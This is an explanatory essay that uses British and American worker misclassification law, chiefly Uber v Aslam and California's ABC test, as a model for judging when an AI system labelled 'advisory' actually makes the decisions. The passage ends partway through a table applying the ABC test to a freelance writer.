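# Worker misclassification law as a model for telling when an AI system decides

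## What is worker misclassification, and why compare it with AI?

Worker misclassification means treating someone as an independent contractor when the law would class them as an employee or worker. Employees work under an employer's direction and have employment rights in return. Independent contractors run their own businesses, sell services to clients, and have few or none of those rights. The hiring firm usually drafts the contract, so it can choose what to call the relationship. Courts in Britain and the United States have learned to look beyond that label and examine who controls the work.

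An organisation's description of its AI system can also differ from how the system is used in practice. Many rules on automated decisions apply only when a system makes the decision. An organisation can stay outside those rules by describing its system as advisory and a human as the decision-maker, even if the human never departs from the system's advice. The method courts use for workers might also identify AI systems that are officially advisory but make the decisions in practice.

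### What turns on the category

Great Britain has three main statuses, which the UK government sets out in a checklist for employers, *Employment status and rights*, last updated in August 2024. Employees have every employment right, some of them only after a qualifying period. Self-employed contractors generally have none. Between them stand people whom the law calls workers: they personally work for someone else and are not running a business with that person as their client or customer. Workers get the minimum wage, paid holidays and protection against discrimination, but no redundancy pay, no maternity leave and no general protection against unfair dismissal. (Employees themselves have had to wait two years for that last right. The Employment Rights Act 2025 shortens the wait to six months, as the law firm Littler notes in *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed*.)

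The middle category can include people who look independent. The government gives the example of a plastic surgeon who works one day a week at a cosmetic surgery practice, decides how to operate, negotiates a day rate and runs other businesses. But the practice sets the place and hours, supplies the equipment and advertises "our surgeon", and the surgeon cannot send a substitute. The government thinks the surgeon is probably a worker.

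American law mostly classifies workers as either employees or independent contractors, and many protections depend on the classification. Das Acevedo (2018), in *Unbundling Freedom in the Sharing Economy*, lists minimum wages and overtime, family and medical leave, equal pay, workplace safety, protection against discrimination and the right to organise, nearly all of which apply only to employees. The statutes do little to clarify who is an employee, and several define one as "an individual employed by an employer". In 1992 the Supreme Court held that such wording requires judges to use the common law control test, which classifies a relationship by who controls the manner and means of the work. That test is older than the rights that now depend on it. It comes from nineteenth-century disputes over when a firm had to pay for injuries its workers caused, and it was based on the idea that whoever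 dictated how a task was done should be responsible for the result.

Federal wage law uses a broader test. A rule that the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced on November 19, effective January 22, 2027, distinguishes people in business for themselves from people who depend economically on an employer for work. Control is still one of two core factors, along with the worker's chance of profit or loss. The department also advises that actual practice matters more than what a contract would allow.

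The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, estimated in 2026 that a typical construction job is worth $62,567 a year to an employee, counting benefits, but between $42,169 and $49,382 to a contractor doing the same job. It put a truck driver's yearly loss at between $13,760 and $23,266. The smaller losses assume that the firm replaces the value of health and retirement benefits with cash, and the larger ones assume that it does not. Both assume unchanged regular pay, so a contractor who could bargain for a much better rate would lose less. Part of the loss is a cost shifted from the firm to the worker, because an employer normally pays half of the Social Security and Medicare contributions and a contractor pays all of them. Public funds also lose money, as yearly social insurance contributions for the construction worker fall from about $10,660 to roughly $7,600 to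 $8,900.

### Why the firm likes to choose the label

These figures show why firms are tempted to misclassify workers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group notes in *Employment rights* that some hirers in Britain, too, would rather treat their staff as self-employed because it saves money and paperwork. A firm can put that label in a standard contract and offer it to thousands of people, who sign because they want the work. Anyone who thinks the label is wrong must then bring a claim. If the label decided whether workers had employment rights, only firms that agreed to those rights would be bound by them.

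So the label does not settle a person's legal status. The UK government warns in its checklist that an employer cannot decide someone's status by what it would like the status to be. *Employment status and employment rights*, the government's fuller guidance for HR and legal professionals, treats the written contract as just one part of the assessment. The UK Supreme Court took that approach in *Uber v Aslam* (2021), when it held that Uber's drivers were workers whatever their contracts called them. California goes further with its ABC test, which presumes that a person is an employee unless the hiring firm proves three conditions. Britain may move in that direction. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, opened on October 14. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it proposes that tribunals presume worker status unless the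 business proves otherwise.

Some people really are in business for themselves, and the contractor label describes them correctly. Das Acevedo did fieldwork among people who work through apps and found that many of them valued having nobody tell them when or how to work. One man drove for Uber from five to ten in the morning so that he could look after his children when school ended. Misclassification is a mismatch between the label and the practice, so finding it requires looking at the practice. The same is true of AI systems labeled "advisory", many of which do only advise.

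### A lender that takes advice

Suppose a lender receives thousands of loan applications a month. An AI system processes each file and recommends approving or declining the loan. A loan officer opens the file, sees the recommendation and signs. The lender's policy calls the software an advisory system, meaning it gives scores or recommendations while a human makes the decision. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions. The loan officer is the reviewer, the human who receives the output and formally decides.

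Two very different offices could have this policy. In one, the officers read the files, call applicants about odd entries and overturn the recommendation when the evidence points the other way. In the other, they sign too quickly to read the files, and their manager wants a written explanation every time they depart from the recommendation. In the second office, the system has, for practical purposes, declined the applicant. Saying that a system "decides" in this sense means that its output determines what happens, without implying anything about intentions or understanding.

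*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers, five of them in finance, about the AI systems they use. The finance workers passed on approvals and denials from automated underwriting software. One banker said that customers ask the person in front of them why they were refused, "even though I didn't make the decision". Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed these circumstances, and they could do little to correct it. Radiologists used software that flagged anomalies, but said they still made the final call. A recruiting director described an arrangement between these two, in which the AI only gave a recommendation but anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each arrangement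 is, but they show that having a human at the last step does not establish who decides.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal from real authority in 1997. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over which decision is made, and it tends to go to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. The loan officers have formal authority in both versions of the office, but they have real authority only where they read the files. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses this distinction to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. This argument is theoretical, since the paper's experiments measure how readily language models change their recommendations, not how often managers follow them.

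### Apparent and actual human involvement

What the officer does can differ from what the applicant sees. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) combines the two in a two-by-two table. The paper counts a human as involved only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases, which can include the power to override the machine. Designing or training the system does not count. The table below uses the paper's four names and adds the lender.

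| | A human really influences the outcome | No human really influences the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software. **The lender, if officers weigh each file.** | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk at a vehicle registration office who has no power to make exceptions. **The lender, if officers sign whatever the system recommends.** |
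| **No human appears to be involved** | *Faux automation*: a delivery robot that looks self-driving while remote workers steer it. | *Full automation*: a lottery. |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that once did a job but now serves only as decoration, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The person in the top right-hand box is a skeuomorph. When the registration clerk insists on a paper insurance card, a driver who has a digital one pleads because dealing with a person makes it seem that a good argument might work. The clerk has no discretion, so no argument can work. An applicant who appeals to the loan officer may be in the same position without knowing it.

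Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a human face has respectable uses. It can ease people into a new technology, and most patients would want to hear terrible news from a person. It also helps a company or agency win acceptance for a system that people might otherwise resist, which gives the organization a reason to keep the human face even after the human has lost influence over decisions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also admit that their boxes reduce matters of degree to either-or categories. For example, a lender's officer who overturns one recommendation in two hundred has some influence, but the table doesn't establish whether that is enough to put the lender in the left-hand column.

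### The two labels side by side

| | "Independent contractor" | "Advisory system" |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the label | The hiring firm, in its contract | The deployer, in its policies and notices |
| What a false label hides | The firm's control over the work | The system's control over the outcome |
| Who gains | The firm, which avoids payroll taxes, overtime and paid leave | The deployer, which avoids rules on automated decisions and keeps the speed of automation |
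| Who loses | The worker, and the social insurance funds | The applicant, who has no real appeal, and the reviewer, who answers for the result |

In both cases, the party that writes the label benefits from it. A false contractor label overstates a person's independence. A false advisory label understates an AI system's influence, and so overstates how independently the loan officer reviewing its recommendation judges. A court in a worker case asks how far the firm directs the driver. The matching question about the lender is how far the recommendation directs the outcome, which the officer's signature alone doesn't show.

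"The system's control" is shorthand, since the lender chose the system and decided how to use it. Park adds that if the lender bought a commercial model, the vendor's training also limits which recommendations the model will give, and that the lender cannot remove those limits by rewording its instructions.

### Limits that a new name can defeat

The label matters most where lawmakers have tried to limit what AI may do. In the European Union, data protection law attaches safeguards to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score could itself be such a decision. American states are writing their own limits. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes a 2025 Texas law that bars algorithms from denying healthcare benefits, and an Illinois bill that would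 keep AI from performing nursing assessments or deciding on triage and discharge. Other bills forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, or require a human to be the "final" decision-maker.

Organizations can get around wording of the latter sort with superficial changes. A hospital can rename its discharge system a discharge adviser and add a box for a nurse's signature without changing which patients go home. A company that has promised never to let AI dismiss anyone can have a manager confirm each dismissal. On paper, AI still makes no decisions, even as the system determines more and more of the outcomes. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become an escape clause, and some bills would excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI once a human has reviewed the document. A California bill on hiring, firing and promotion addresses this problem by requiring the human reviewer to gather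 independent evidence about the worker, so a signature alone would not be enough.

Employment law has dealt with this kind of renaming for much longer, so it is a good place to look for a method. Yet no court appears to have applied that method to AI, and no scholar appears to have fully set out how to do so. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, comes nearest. Yao applies the independent contractor test to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, to work out who pays when they cause harm. A user who asks an agent to arrange a speaking slot at Davos sets the goal and leaves the means to the agent, as a client does with a contractor. If the agent then commits the user to an expensive sponsorship, responsibility may fall on the developer or deployer that failed to restrain it. But where a human follows AI advice, as the loan officer does, Yao uses professional malpractice law instead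 of the control test. Malpractice law allocates blame for bad advice, so a regulator who wants to know whether the lender's system decides would need a different test. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, also connects the two subjects, but treats AI as a tool for classifying workers. A control test for advisory systems is therefore a proposal that no court is bound to follow.

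## How did the UK Supreme Court look past Uber's contracts?

In 2016 about 40,000 people in the UK drove for Uber, some 30,000 of them in the London area. To use the app, they had to accept a contract under which they did not work for Uber. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, asked an employment tribunal to find that they did work for Uber. They wanted the minimum wage and paid holidays, and Aslam also claimed protection as a whistleblower. The law gives those rights to all workers, so the case depended on whether the drivers were workers.

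The tribunal sided with the drivers. Uber lost its appeals to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, to the Court of Appeal by two to one in 2018, and to the Supreme Court on February 19, 2021. Lord Leggatt (2021) gave the only Supreme Court judgment, in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others*, and the five other justices agreed.

The court had to decide whether the drivers worked for Uber or for the passengers. The rest of the definition of a worker was not in dispute, since everyone accepted that the drivers did the driving themselves and nobody suggested that Uber was their customer.

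### A booking agent that no driver had appointed

Uber argued that the drivers drove for the passengers. In its written agreement with each driver, Uber BV, the Dutch parent company that owns the app, described itself as a technology supplier that also collected fares on the driver's behalf. Uber London, the subsidiary licensed to take minicab bookings, was supposedly the drivers' booking agent. When it accepted a booking, it created a contract between driver and passenger and had no further part in that contract. On this account, each driver was a small business that paid Uber a fee for software and customers, which was 20% of the fare in Aslam's and Farrar's cases. Uber addressed the agreement to "an independent company in the business of providing transportation services", which would engage its own drivers, but the vast majority of those who signed up were individuals.

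Leggatt found a flaw that would have defeated Uber's case under ordinary contract law. A person cannot become someone's agent just by saying so, because the other person has to authorise them. The drivers had no written agreement with Uber London. The clause about agency was in the terms that passengers accepted, and there was no evidence that any driver had received them. Uber's counsel suggested that drivers appointed Uber London as their agent when they brought their licences and insurance papers to its office. Leggatt thought it more natural to infer that they were applying for a job. If Uber London was not the drivers' agent, it was taking bookings on its own account and needed drivers to carry them out.

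So Uber would have lost even without a new legal principle. Leggatt went on because the case raised a wider question, whether a court classifying a relationship should start from the written agreements at all. His answer is the part of the judgment that matters for other labels, such as "advisory system".

### What *Autoclenz* had established

Ten years earlier, in *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), the Supreme Court had decided a case about a group of car valeters. The contracts they signed called them subcontractors and said that the company did not have to offer them work, that they did not have to accept it, and that they could send substitutes. In practice, both sides understood that the valeters would turn up whenever there was work and do it themselves.

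Ordinary contract law makes it hard for a court to act on a mismatch like this. Courts presume that a written contract contains the whole agreement, and people are bound by what they sign even if they haven't read it. Someone who thinks the document is inaccurate generally has to show that there was a mistake in recording the agreement. A court can disregard a term as a sham, but strictly, a sham requires both sides to have intended the false appearance, and a valeter who signs a standard form to get work probably did not. Ruling for the valeters, Lord Clarke held that these rules do not confine an employment tribunal. The tribunal should look for the true agreement in all the circumstances, of which the document is only one, and should consider who had the bargaining power.

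Uber argued that *Autoclenz* did not help its drivers, because it allowed a tribunal to set aside only terms that practice contradicted, and Uber's terms and practice were consistent. Lord Justice Underhill, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, agreed. He thought that *Autoclenz* did not give tribunals a "free hand" to disregard terms that matched how people worked merely because the terms were unfair and the drivers might have refused them if they had more bargaining power. This objection is serious because a contract can be one-sided and still accurate, and a well-advised firm will try to make its contract accurate in every detail that a tribunal might check.

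### Starting from the purpose of the statute

Leggatt replied that Uber was asking the wrong question, because the drivers were claiming a right created by an Act of Parliament, not enforcing a promise. Workers have a right to the minimum wage whatever the terms of their contracts, so the court's main task was to interpret the Act. British courts interpret legislation purposively, asking what a provision is for and then whether Parliament intended it to cover the facts of the case, viewed realistically. They disregard facts that have no bearing on that purpose.

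According to Leggatt, these rights exist to protect vulnerable people from low pay, excessive hours and other unfair treatment. Employees need protection because they are subordinate to their employers and depend on them. Parliament extended some of the rights to workers because people without an employment contract can be in much the same position, but it left out contractors who are independent enough to look after themselves. Leggatt took this explanation from a 2002 judgment by Underhill, who later dissented in Uber's favour.

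If that is the purpose, a tribunal cannot start from the written contract. Parliament intervened because employers can usually dictate the terms, so starting from those terms would bring back the problem Parliament was trying to solve. Uber's lawyers had drafted the agreement, drivers had to accept it before they could log on, and Leggatt doubted that many had read it. If a court began with Uber's description and kept to it whenever the facts allowed more than one reading, Uber would be deciding whether minimum wage law applied to Uber. Leggatt therefore refused to let the firm's wording settle the matter even provisionally. The same argument applies wherever the party that a rule is supposed to bind also writes the description used to decide whether the rule applies, as a deployer does when it calls its own system advisory.

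Leggatt's second ground was that the employment statutes make void any term that purports to exclude or limit the rights they create. Under one clause of Uber's agreement, Uber and its affiliates "do not, and shall not be deemed to, direct or control" the drivers. Although worded as a statement of fact rather than a waiver of rights, the clause might have prevented a driver from proving in court that Uber controlled the work, because English law sometimes holds people to facts they have accepted in a contract, even facts they know to be untrue. Leggatt saw no difference in aim between that clause and one in which the driver agreed to go without the minimum wage, and both were void. He thought the same reasoning could justify the result in *Autoclenz*, since the tribunal's findings suggested that the company had included its terms about subcontractors and substitutes to prevent employment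 law from applying.

A tribunal that sets the label aside can look at control, which Leggatt called "a touchstone" of subordination and dependence. The more control a firm exercises over the work, the stronger the case that the person doing it is a worker. The Supreme Court had relied on other signs in 2014, when it held that a solicitor who was a member of a law firm's partnership was a worker because she was an integral part of its business and could not market her services as a solicitor to anyone else.

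### The five findings

The employment tribunal had examined in detail how Uber ran its service, and Leggatt emphasised five of its findings.

Lord Leggatt began with pay, which he described as "of major importance". The app calculated every fare, and drivers could not charge more. They could charge less, but Uber still took its fee on the full amount, so the drivers bore the whole discount. Uber also set that fee, and it could refund a passenger at the driver's expense, sometimes without consulting the driver.

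Uber also dictated the terms of its agreement with drivers and the terms on which they carried passengers.

The third finding concerned the choice of rides. Drivers had ten seconds to respond to a request. The app showed them the passenger's first name and rating but hid the destination until pick-up, so they could not refuse a trip because of where it was going. Uber also monitored how many requests each driver accepted. Drivers whose rate fell below a set level, 80% according to evidence before the tribunal, received increasingly stern warnings. If they did not improve and then declined three trips in a row, the app logged them off for ten minutes. An internal Uber document called this a "penalty", and Leggatt compared its effect to docking an employee's pay. Uber objected that refusals delayed and annoyed passengers. Leggatt accepted this but reasoned that a system of control can make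 excellent commercial sense and still put drivers in a subordinate position. Similarly, a lender may have good reasons for making loan officers justify every departure from a recommendation, but the requirement still constrains them.

Uber controlled how drivers did the job, too. Drivers supplied their own cars, but only from Uber's list of makes and models. They could ignore the app's directions, but they risked losing money if the passenger complained about the route. After each trip the passenger rated the driver from 1 to 5. Drivers who had done at least 200 trips and averaged below 4.4 went through Uber's "quality interventions", and if their ratings did not recover, Uber deactivated their accounts. Uber used the ratings only to manage drivers and decide whom to remove, whereas many platforms publish ratings to help customers choose between sellers. Uber's passengers could not choose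 their driver. Leggatt called this use of ratings "a classic form of subordination".

Finally, Uber limited contact between drivers and passengers. Neither could see the other's phone number, drivers could not exchange contact details with passengers, and Uber handled payments and complaints. For every trip, the app produced an "invoice" from the driver to the passenger, but the passenger never received it.

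This produced a standardised service in which drivers were interchangeable and passengers were loyal to Uber. Drivers could not raise their prices, offer anything distinctive or build up regular customers, so in practice they could earn more only by working longer hours. Uber exercised very little of this control by giving orders, and mostly controlled what drivers knew when they made a choice and what happened to them if they didn't choose what Uber wanted. Atkinson and Dhorajiwala, in *The Future of Employment*, expect the Court's recognition of indirect control, including nudges and monitoring, to matter for other people whose managers rely on algorithms.

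Uber also argued that the court should discount the things that minicab licensing rules obliged it to do. Leggatt rejected this argument, reasoning that if the law requires Uber London to control the service, that tends to show that the company cannot lawfully be a mere agent.

### The freedom drivers kept

Leggatt acknowledged that drivers had real freedom. They chose when to work, for how long, and where within the area their licence covered. They wore no uniform, could decline any particular request, and could drive for Uber's competitors.

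But this was mostly freedom over whether to work, and the five findings were about what happened after a driver logged on. Many waiters, fruit pickers and building labourers work for the same employer on and off, with no obligations on either side in between. English courts had already held that such people can be workers, or even employees, while they are working. The drivers claimed only to be workers while they were working. Leggatt accepted that in some cases intermittent work may also be evidence of independence on the job.

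The court also had to decide when a driver was working. Uber said that work began when the passenger got in, or at the earliest when the driver accepted the trip. The court agreed with the tribunal that drivers were working whenever they had the app on, were inside their licensed area, and were ready and willing to take trips. Uber's welcome pack described logging on as "going on duty", and the log-off penalty implied that a driver on duty had to accept at least some trips. This part of the ruling depends more on the facts of the case than the rest does. A driver who waits with two rival apps open is harder to describe as being at Uber's disposal, and Leggatt said that the answer would then be a matter of degree. The tribunal had no evidence that a rival app was operating in London in 2016.

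### Why a hotel website is different

Like Uber, websites that sell hotel rooms write standard terms, take the payment, deduct a fee and deal with complaints. Leggatt found that Uber's drivers were workers because of Uber's control over them, but he readily treated hotels as independent businesses because the websites lack that control. A hotel sets its own prices and decides what kind of place to be. Customers choose between hotels, with the help of published ratings, and can book directly next time.

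Uber relied on a 2004 case in which the Court of Appeal held that a minicab firm did not employ its drivers. About 225 drivers paid the firm a weekly fee for access to its bookings and kept every fare. Leggatt did not decide whether that ruling was right, but he pointed out that the firm, unlike Uber, received no money from individual trips.

Uber also relied heavily on *Secret Hotels2* (2014), in which the Supreme Court had started from the contracts. A company sold holiday accommodation through a website, and the Court had to decide whether, for value added tax, the company was the hotels' agent or was buying rooms and reselling them. Lord Neuberger first examined the terms of the documents, then checked whether they matched the economic reality, and concluded that the company was an agent.

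Leggatt explained the difference by pointing to the purposes of the two laws. VAT law generally lets businesses choose how to organise their transactions, even to reduce their tax, as long as the arrangement is not abusive. It therefore makes sense to begin with the contract in a VAT case, but not under employment law, which takes that choice away. Leggatt added that the company in *Secret Hotels2* would also have been an agent under employment law, because it operated like the other hotel websites. The case shows that courts look past labels only when a rule's purpose would fail if the regulated party could choose the label. Anyone who wants to apply the *Uber* method to AI systems has to show this for each rule.

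### What is left of the contract

The written agreement still counts as evidence. Leggatt accepted that the parties' conduct may show that they treated the document as the record of their rights. But the law does not presume this, and a tribunal must disregard any term that merely classifies the relationship or is meant to exclude statutory protection. In 2022, by contrast, Australia's High Court gave the written contract far more weight.

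Atkinson and Dhorajiwala welcome the ruling and think that in practice it shifts the burden of persuasion. After *Autoclenz*, claimants had to show that the written contract was false, whereas now the firm has to persuade the tribunal to give it weight. That should be easier if the two sides negotiated the contract than if the firm offered it take-it-or-leave-it. They also point out that the statute still requires some contract between worker and employer, but that this requirement has become flexible. The Supreme Court found a contract between the drivers and Uber London, even though the drivers had signed nothing with that company.

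Commentators disagree about how the new approach relates to *Autoclenz*. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the lawyers Alan Bogg and Michael Ford had distinguished two readings of *Autoclenz*. In the first, a tribunal looks for the parties' true agreement, and in the second, it asks whether the statute, given its purpose, covers their relationship. Bogg and Ford preferred the statutory reading and would have reserved the contractual one for the more blatant cases of manipulation. Atkinson and Dhorajiwala answer that tribunals need both, at different stages. Tribunals use the statute's purpose to decide what kind of relationship counts, and look at what really happens to decide whether a particular person is in one.

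They criticise Leggatt for treating the purpose of employment law as beyond doubt and giving little argument for his account of it. They also say it is unclear whether a court should look for what Parliament intended or for the best justification of the law as it stands, and that different statutes may have different purposes. In another 2021 case the Supreme Court described the minimum wage as correcting market failures, which is not obviously the same as protecting subordinate workers. If the purposes differ, a person could be a worker under one Act and not under another.

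Control is an imperfect proxy as well. In an earlier version of their article, on the UK Labour Law Blog, Atkinson and Dhorajiwala mention company directors, who can count as employees although nobody controls them in this way. Leggatt also did not explain how much control separates an employee from a worker, now that both categories seem to serve the same purpose. The example of the law firm's partner shows that he did not think control was all that mattered, but he did not say exactly how to weigh it against dependence. These doubts matter most in borderline cases, and he did not regard Uber's as one. He thought the tribunal could not reasonably have reached any other conclusion.

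### How tribunals have used the ruling

Ford later applied the ruling as a deputy judge in the Employment Appeal Tribunal. In *Mr A Manning v Walker Crips Investment Management Ltd*, Ford (2023) criticised an employment judge for accepting a clause as genuine without considering that nobody had ever used it, a fact he regarded as especially important after *Uber*. He also held that the judge should have given no weight to a clause calling the claimant an independent contractor when deciding worker status.

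Other decisions give the written contract more weight. Mark Ter-Berg, a dentist, sold three practices to a company and stayed on as an associate, under a contract based on the British Dental Association's standard form. In 2023 the appeal tribunal decided that written terms can be considered along with the other facts. The law firm Menzies Law saw this as a revival for written terms after *Uber*, though the revival was modest. Ter-Berg could send a substitute only because of "ill health or other cause", and another firm, DAC Beachcroft, concluded that tribunals will examine a substitution clause more closely the more restrictive it is. The appeal tribunal sent the case back for reconsideration. In 2025, according to Employment Cases Update's *Ter-Berg v Malde and Hancock*, it also allowed his appeal against a finding that he was not a worker.

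Courts have also applied this approach to arrangements with more parties. Jason Lutz flew for Ryanair as a pilot through an agency, with a service company in between. According to Chambers and Partners' *Agency workers and worker status*, the employment tribunal called the service company arrangement a "fiction" and the substitution clause a "sham". The Court of Appeal, in a judgment written by Underhill, upheld the tribunal's conclusion that the agency employed Lutz for the purposes of the working time rules for aircrew. Old Square Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Jason Lutz v Ryanair DAC* notes that the court confirmed the wide scope of worker status, citing *Autoclenz* and *Uber*. The agency then appealed to the UK Supreme Court (2025).

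### Writing control into the statute

These tests are case law, and people have to litigate to benefit from them. An earlier government considered putting them into legislation but decided against it. It reasoned that the three categories were flexible and that reform would bring cost and short-term uncertainty while businesses were still recovering from the pandemic, according to Deloitte's *Government decided against introduction of employment status legislation*. CIPD's *Tracking UK law changes under the Employment Rights Act 2025* describes the Labour government's promise to consult on merging employees and workers into a single status. The consultation was then delayed. In December 2025 the Labour MP Andy McDonald complained to the New Statesman (2025) that each delay harmed people "stuck in bogus self-employment". By September 2026 Labour's Jonathan Reynolds was promising that closing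 the loophole would bring the living wage to up to 100,000 workers, according to *Reynolds vows to close bogus self-employment loophole* (Jones, 2026).

The consultation that finally opened in October 2026 is narrower than originally promised. Employees and workers would remain separate categories, and a single status is now only a longer-term goal. But the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade proposes putting less emphasis on whether people do the work personally. At present, a genuine right to send a substitute can defeat a claim to worker status, and Deliveroo's riders lost their case on that point. Under the proposed wording, as Osborne Clarke reports it, a tribunal would ask whether someone provides services personally "and/or" is under a significant level of direction or control. A person under enough control could be a worker even with a valid substitution clause.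 The change would write the importance of control into the definition, so judges would not have to derive it from the statute's purpose, as Leggatt did.

The proposed presumption of worker status would be less new, since minimum wage law already contains one. Leggatt noted that the drivers' case did not depend on that existing presumption. The new one would apply in tribunal proceedings generally. It would not presume that anyone is an employee, and claimants would still have to prove that the firm had breached their rights, for example by underpaying them for holidays. Tribunals could also impose an extra penalty on a business that keeps denying someone's status after losing a case brought by colleagues in a similar position. The consultation closes on January 8, 2027, and the government has not confirmed when any change would take effect.

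## How does the ABC test work?

California's ABC test requires a hiring firm to prove three conditions to treat someone as a contractor. It is a stronger form of the presumption that Britain is considering. Other states had used versions of the test for years, many only for unemployment insurance. The California Supreme Court adopted it for the state's wage and hour rules in *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about delivery drivers.

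### The drivers at Dynamex

Dynamex is a same-day courier company that delivers for the public and for large customers such as Office Depot and Home Depot. Until 2004 it treated its California drivers as employees. Then it converted them all to contractors because its managers concluded that this would be cheaper. Drivers now had to supply their own vehicles and pay for fuel, tolls, maintenance and insurance. Charles Lee signed a contractor agreement in January 2005, made deliveries for 15 days, and sued in April on behalf of himself and other drivers. He alleged that the drivers were doing essentially the same work in the same way as when Dynamex had treated them as employees.

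Some facts suggested that Dynamex's drivers were employees, and others that they were independent contractors. Dynamex found the customers, set the prices they paid, tracked the packages and could end a driver's contract without cause on three days' notice. Its dispatchers chose which deliveries to offer, and it generally expected drivers to wear Dynamex shirts, which they bought themselves. But drivers mostly chose their own days, routes and order of deliveries. They could turn down a delivery if they said so promptly, work for rival couriers, and hire other people to do the driving.

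### Weighing ten factors

Until then, California courts had followed *Borello* (1989), a case about families who picked cucumbers under a "sharefarmer" agreement. The grower argued that they were contractors because nobody supervised the picking, they shared the profit or loss from the crop, and they had agreed in writing that they were not employees. The court held that they were employees. The grower did not need to supervise the picking, because there is only one correct way to pick a cucumber and paying by results ensured quality. The grower controlled everything else, from planting to sale.

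Under *Borello*, a judge mainly considers whether the hirer has the right to control the manner and means of the work. The trial judge in *Dynamex* listed nine further factors:

- whether the hirer can dismiss the person at will
- whether the person has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in that occupation usually work under supervision
- how much skill the work takes
- who supplies the tools and the workplace
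- how long the work lasts
- whether pay is by time or by the job
- whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business
- what the two sides believe their relationship to be

The judge weighs them together in light of the statute's purpose, much as Lord Leggatt later did in *Uber*. There is no formula for combining them.

When the trial judge applied this list to the Dynamex drivers, the results were mixed. The company could dismiss any driver at will, which suggested employment. But its control over the details varied with the driver and the customer. Pay varied in the same way, so each driver's chance of making a profit depended on an individual deal. The judge thought that *Borello*'s main factor would require looking at drivers one by one, and let them sue as a group only because the wage rules also contained broader definitions of employment.

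The California Supreme Court saw two general problems with weighing many factors. Firms and workers often cannot tell in advance how a court will classify the workers. A firm that knows the factors can also divide its staff into groups and adjust their conditions to fit those factors. Judge Frank Easterbrook had raised the first problem in 1987 about federal law, objecting to an approach in which "no one can know where he stands until litigation has been completed".

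The court relied on the wording of California's wage rules, under which employing someone includes to "suffer or permit" them to work. The phrase comes from early child labour laws, under which courts had held a mining company liable for injuries to a boy whom the miners themselves paid to carry water. It covers people whom a business never formally hired. Read literally, though, it would also make a shop the employer of any plumber who came to fix a leak. The court adopted the ABC test to distinguish workers like the plumber from people who really work in the hirer's business.

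### The three conditions

Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), signed in September 2019, put the test into legislation and extended it to the rest of the state's Labor Code and to unemployment insurance. Under section 2775 of the California Labor Code, a person who provides labour or services for pay is an employee unless the hiring entity shows that all three of these conditions hold:

- **A.** The worker is "free from the control and direction of the hiring entity", both on paper and in practice.
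- **B.** The work is "outside the usual course of the hiring entity's business".
- **C.** The worker is "customarily engaged in an independently established trade, occupation, or business", and that business does the same kind of work as the worker does for the hiring entity.

The California Supreme Court explained each condition with cases from states that already used the test. Fleece on Earth, a children's clothing company in Vermont, failed condition A. Its knitters and sewers worked at home on their own machines and chose their own hours, but the company supplied the yarn and the patterns, and a pattern determines how to knit the sweater. Vermont's highest court held in 2007 that the company had as much control over a sweater made at home at midnight as over one made in a factory during the day. In 2016 the same court decided that a construction company had satisfied condition A for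 a specialist in historic restoration. He set his own schedule, worked unsupervised, bought his materials on his own business credit card, and had refused a job with the company because he wanted to control his own activities.

He satisfied condition B as well, since the restoration work required equipment and expertise that the company lacked and did not need for its ordinary projects. A Maine timber company lost on the same condition in 1998. It bought standing trees, had them cut and sold the wood, but argued that cutting was outside its usual business because it owned no harvesting equipment. The court ruled that cutting was an integral part of that business.

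Condition C requires the person to have an independent business, not just permission to work for others. A Massachusetts courier firm failed to meet this condition in 2002 because it had no evidence that its bicycle courier had his own clients, advertised, or offered his services to anyone else. By contrast, Connecticut's highest court ruled in 2017 that an agency had been wrong to find the condition unmet for some car repair appraisers only because nothing showed that they had worked for other businesses. The appraisers had their own licences, home offices, equipment and business cards, and they had looked for other clients.

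A firm must prove all three conditions to win. A judge can take them in any order and stop at the first one the firm fails to prove. The California Supreme Court recommended considering B or C first, because they are often easier to decide than A, the degree of control. California firms already had the burden of proof under the older law, but they could win by showing that the factors favoured them on balance. Under the ABC test, strong evidence on one condition cannot make up for weak evidence on another.

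Condition B looks decisive for the Dynamex drivers, because the company's entire business is delivery. The seven justices did not formally decide that point, because they were reviewing only whether the drivers could sue as a group. They unanimously held that the drivers could, since conditions B and C raised the same questions for everyone in the group.

### One writer under two tests

Federal wage law has the same "suffer or permit" wording, but federal courts interpret it through the "economic reality" test, weighing a list of factors to decide whether a person depends economically on the hiring business. The Labor Department's 2026 rule is also based on this test. Suppose a freelance writer works from home, sells articles to five magazines, negotiates each fee and advertises for more clients. One of the magazines wants to know whether the writer is its employee.

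| Question | The writer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic reality test** | | |
| How much does the magazine control the work? | It sets the topic, length and deadline | Suggests contractor |
| Can the writer make a profit or a loss? | Yes, by negotiating fees and finding clients | Suggests contractor |
| Does the work take skill and initiative? | Yes | Suggests contractor |
| Is the relationship lasting? | No, each article is a separate deal | Suggests contractor |
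| Is the work integral to the magazine's business? | Yes, the magazine sells articles | Suggests employee |
| *All factors together* | | *Probably a contractor* |
| **ABC test** | | |
| A. Is the writer free from control? | Probably | Met |
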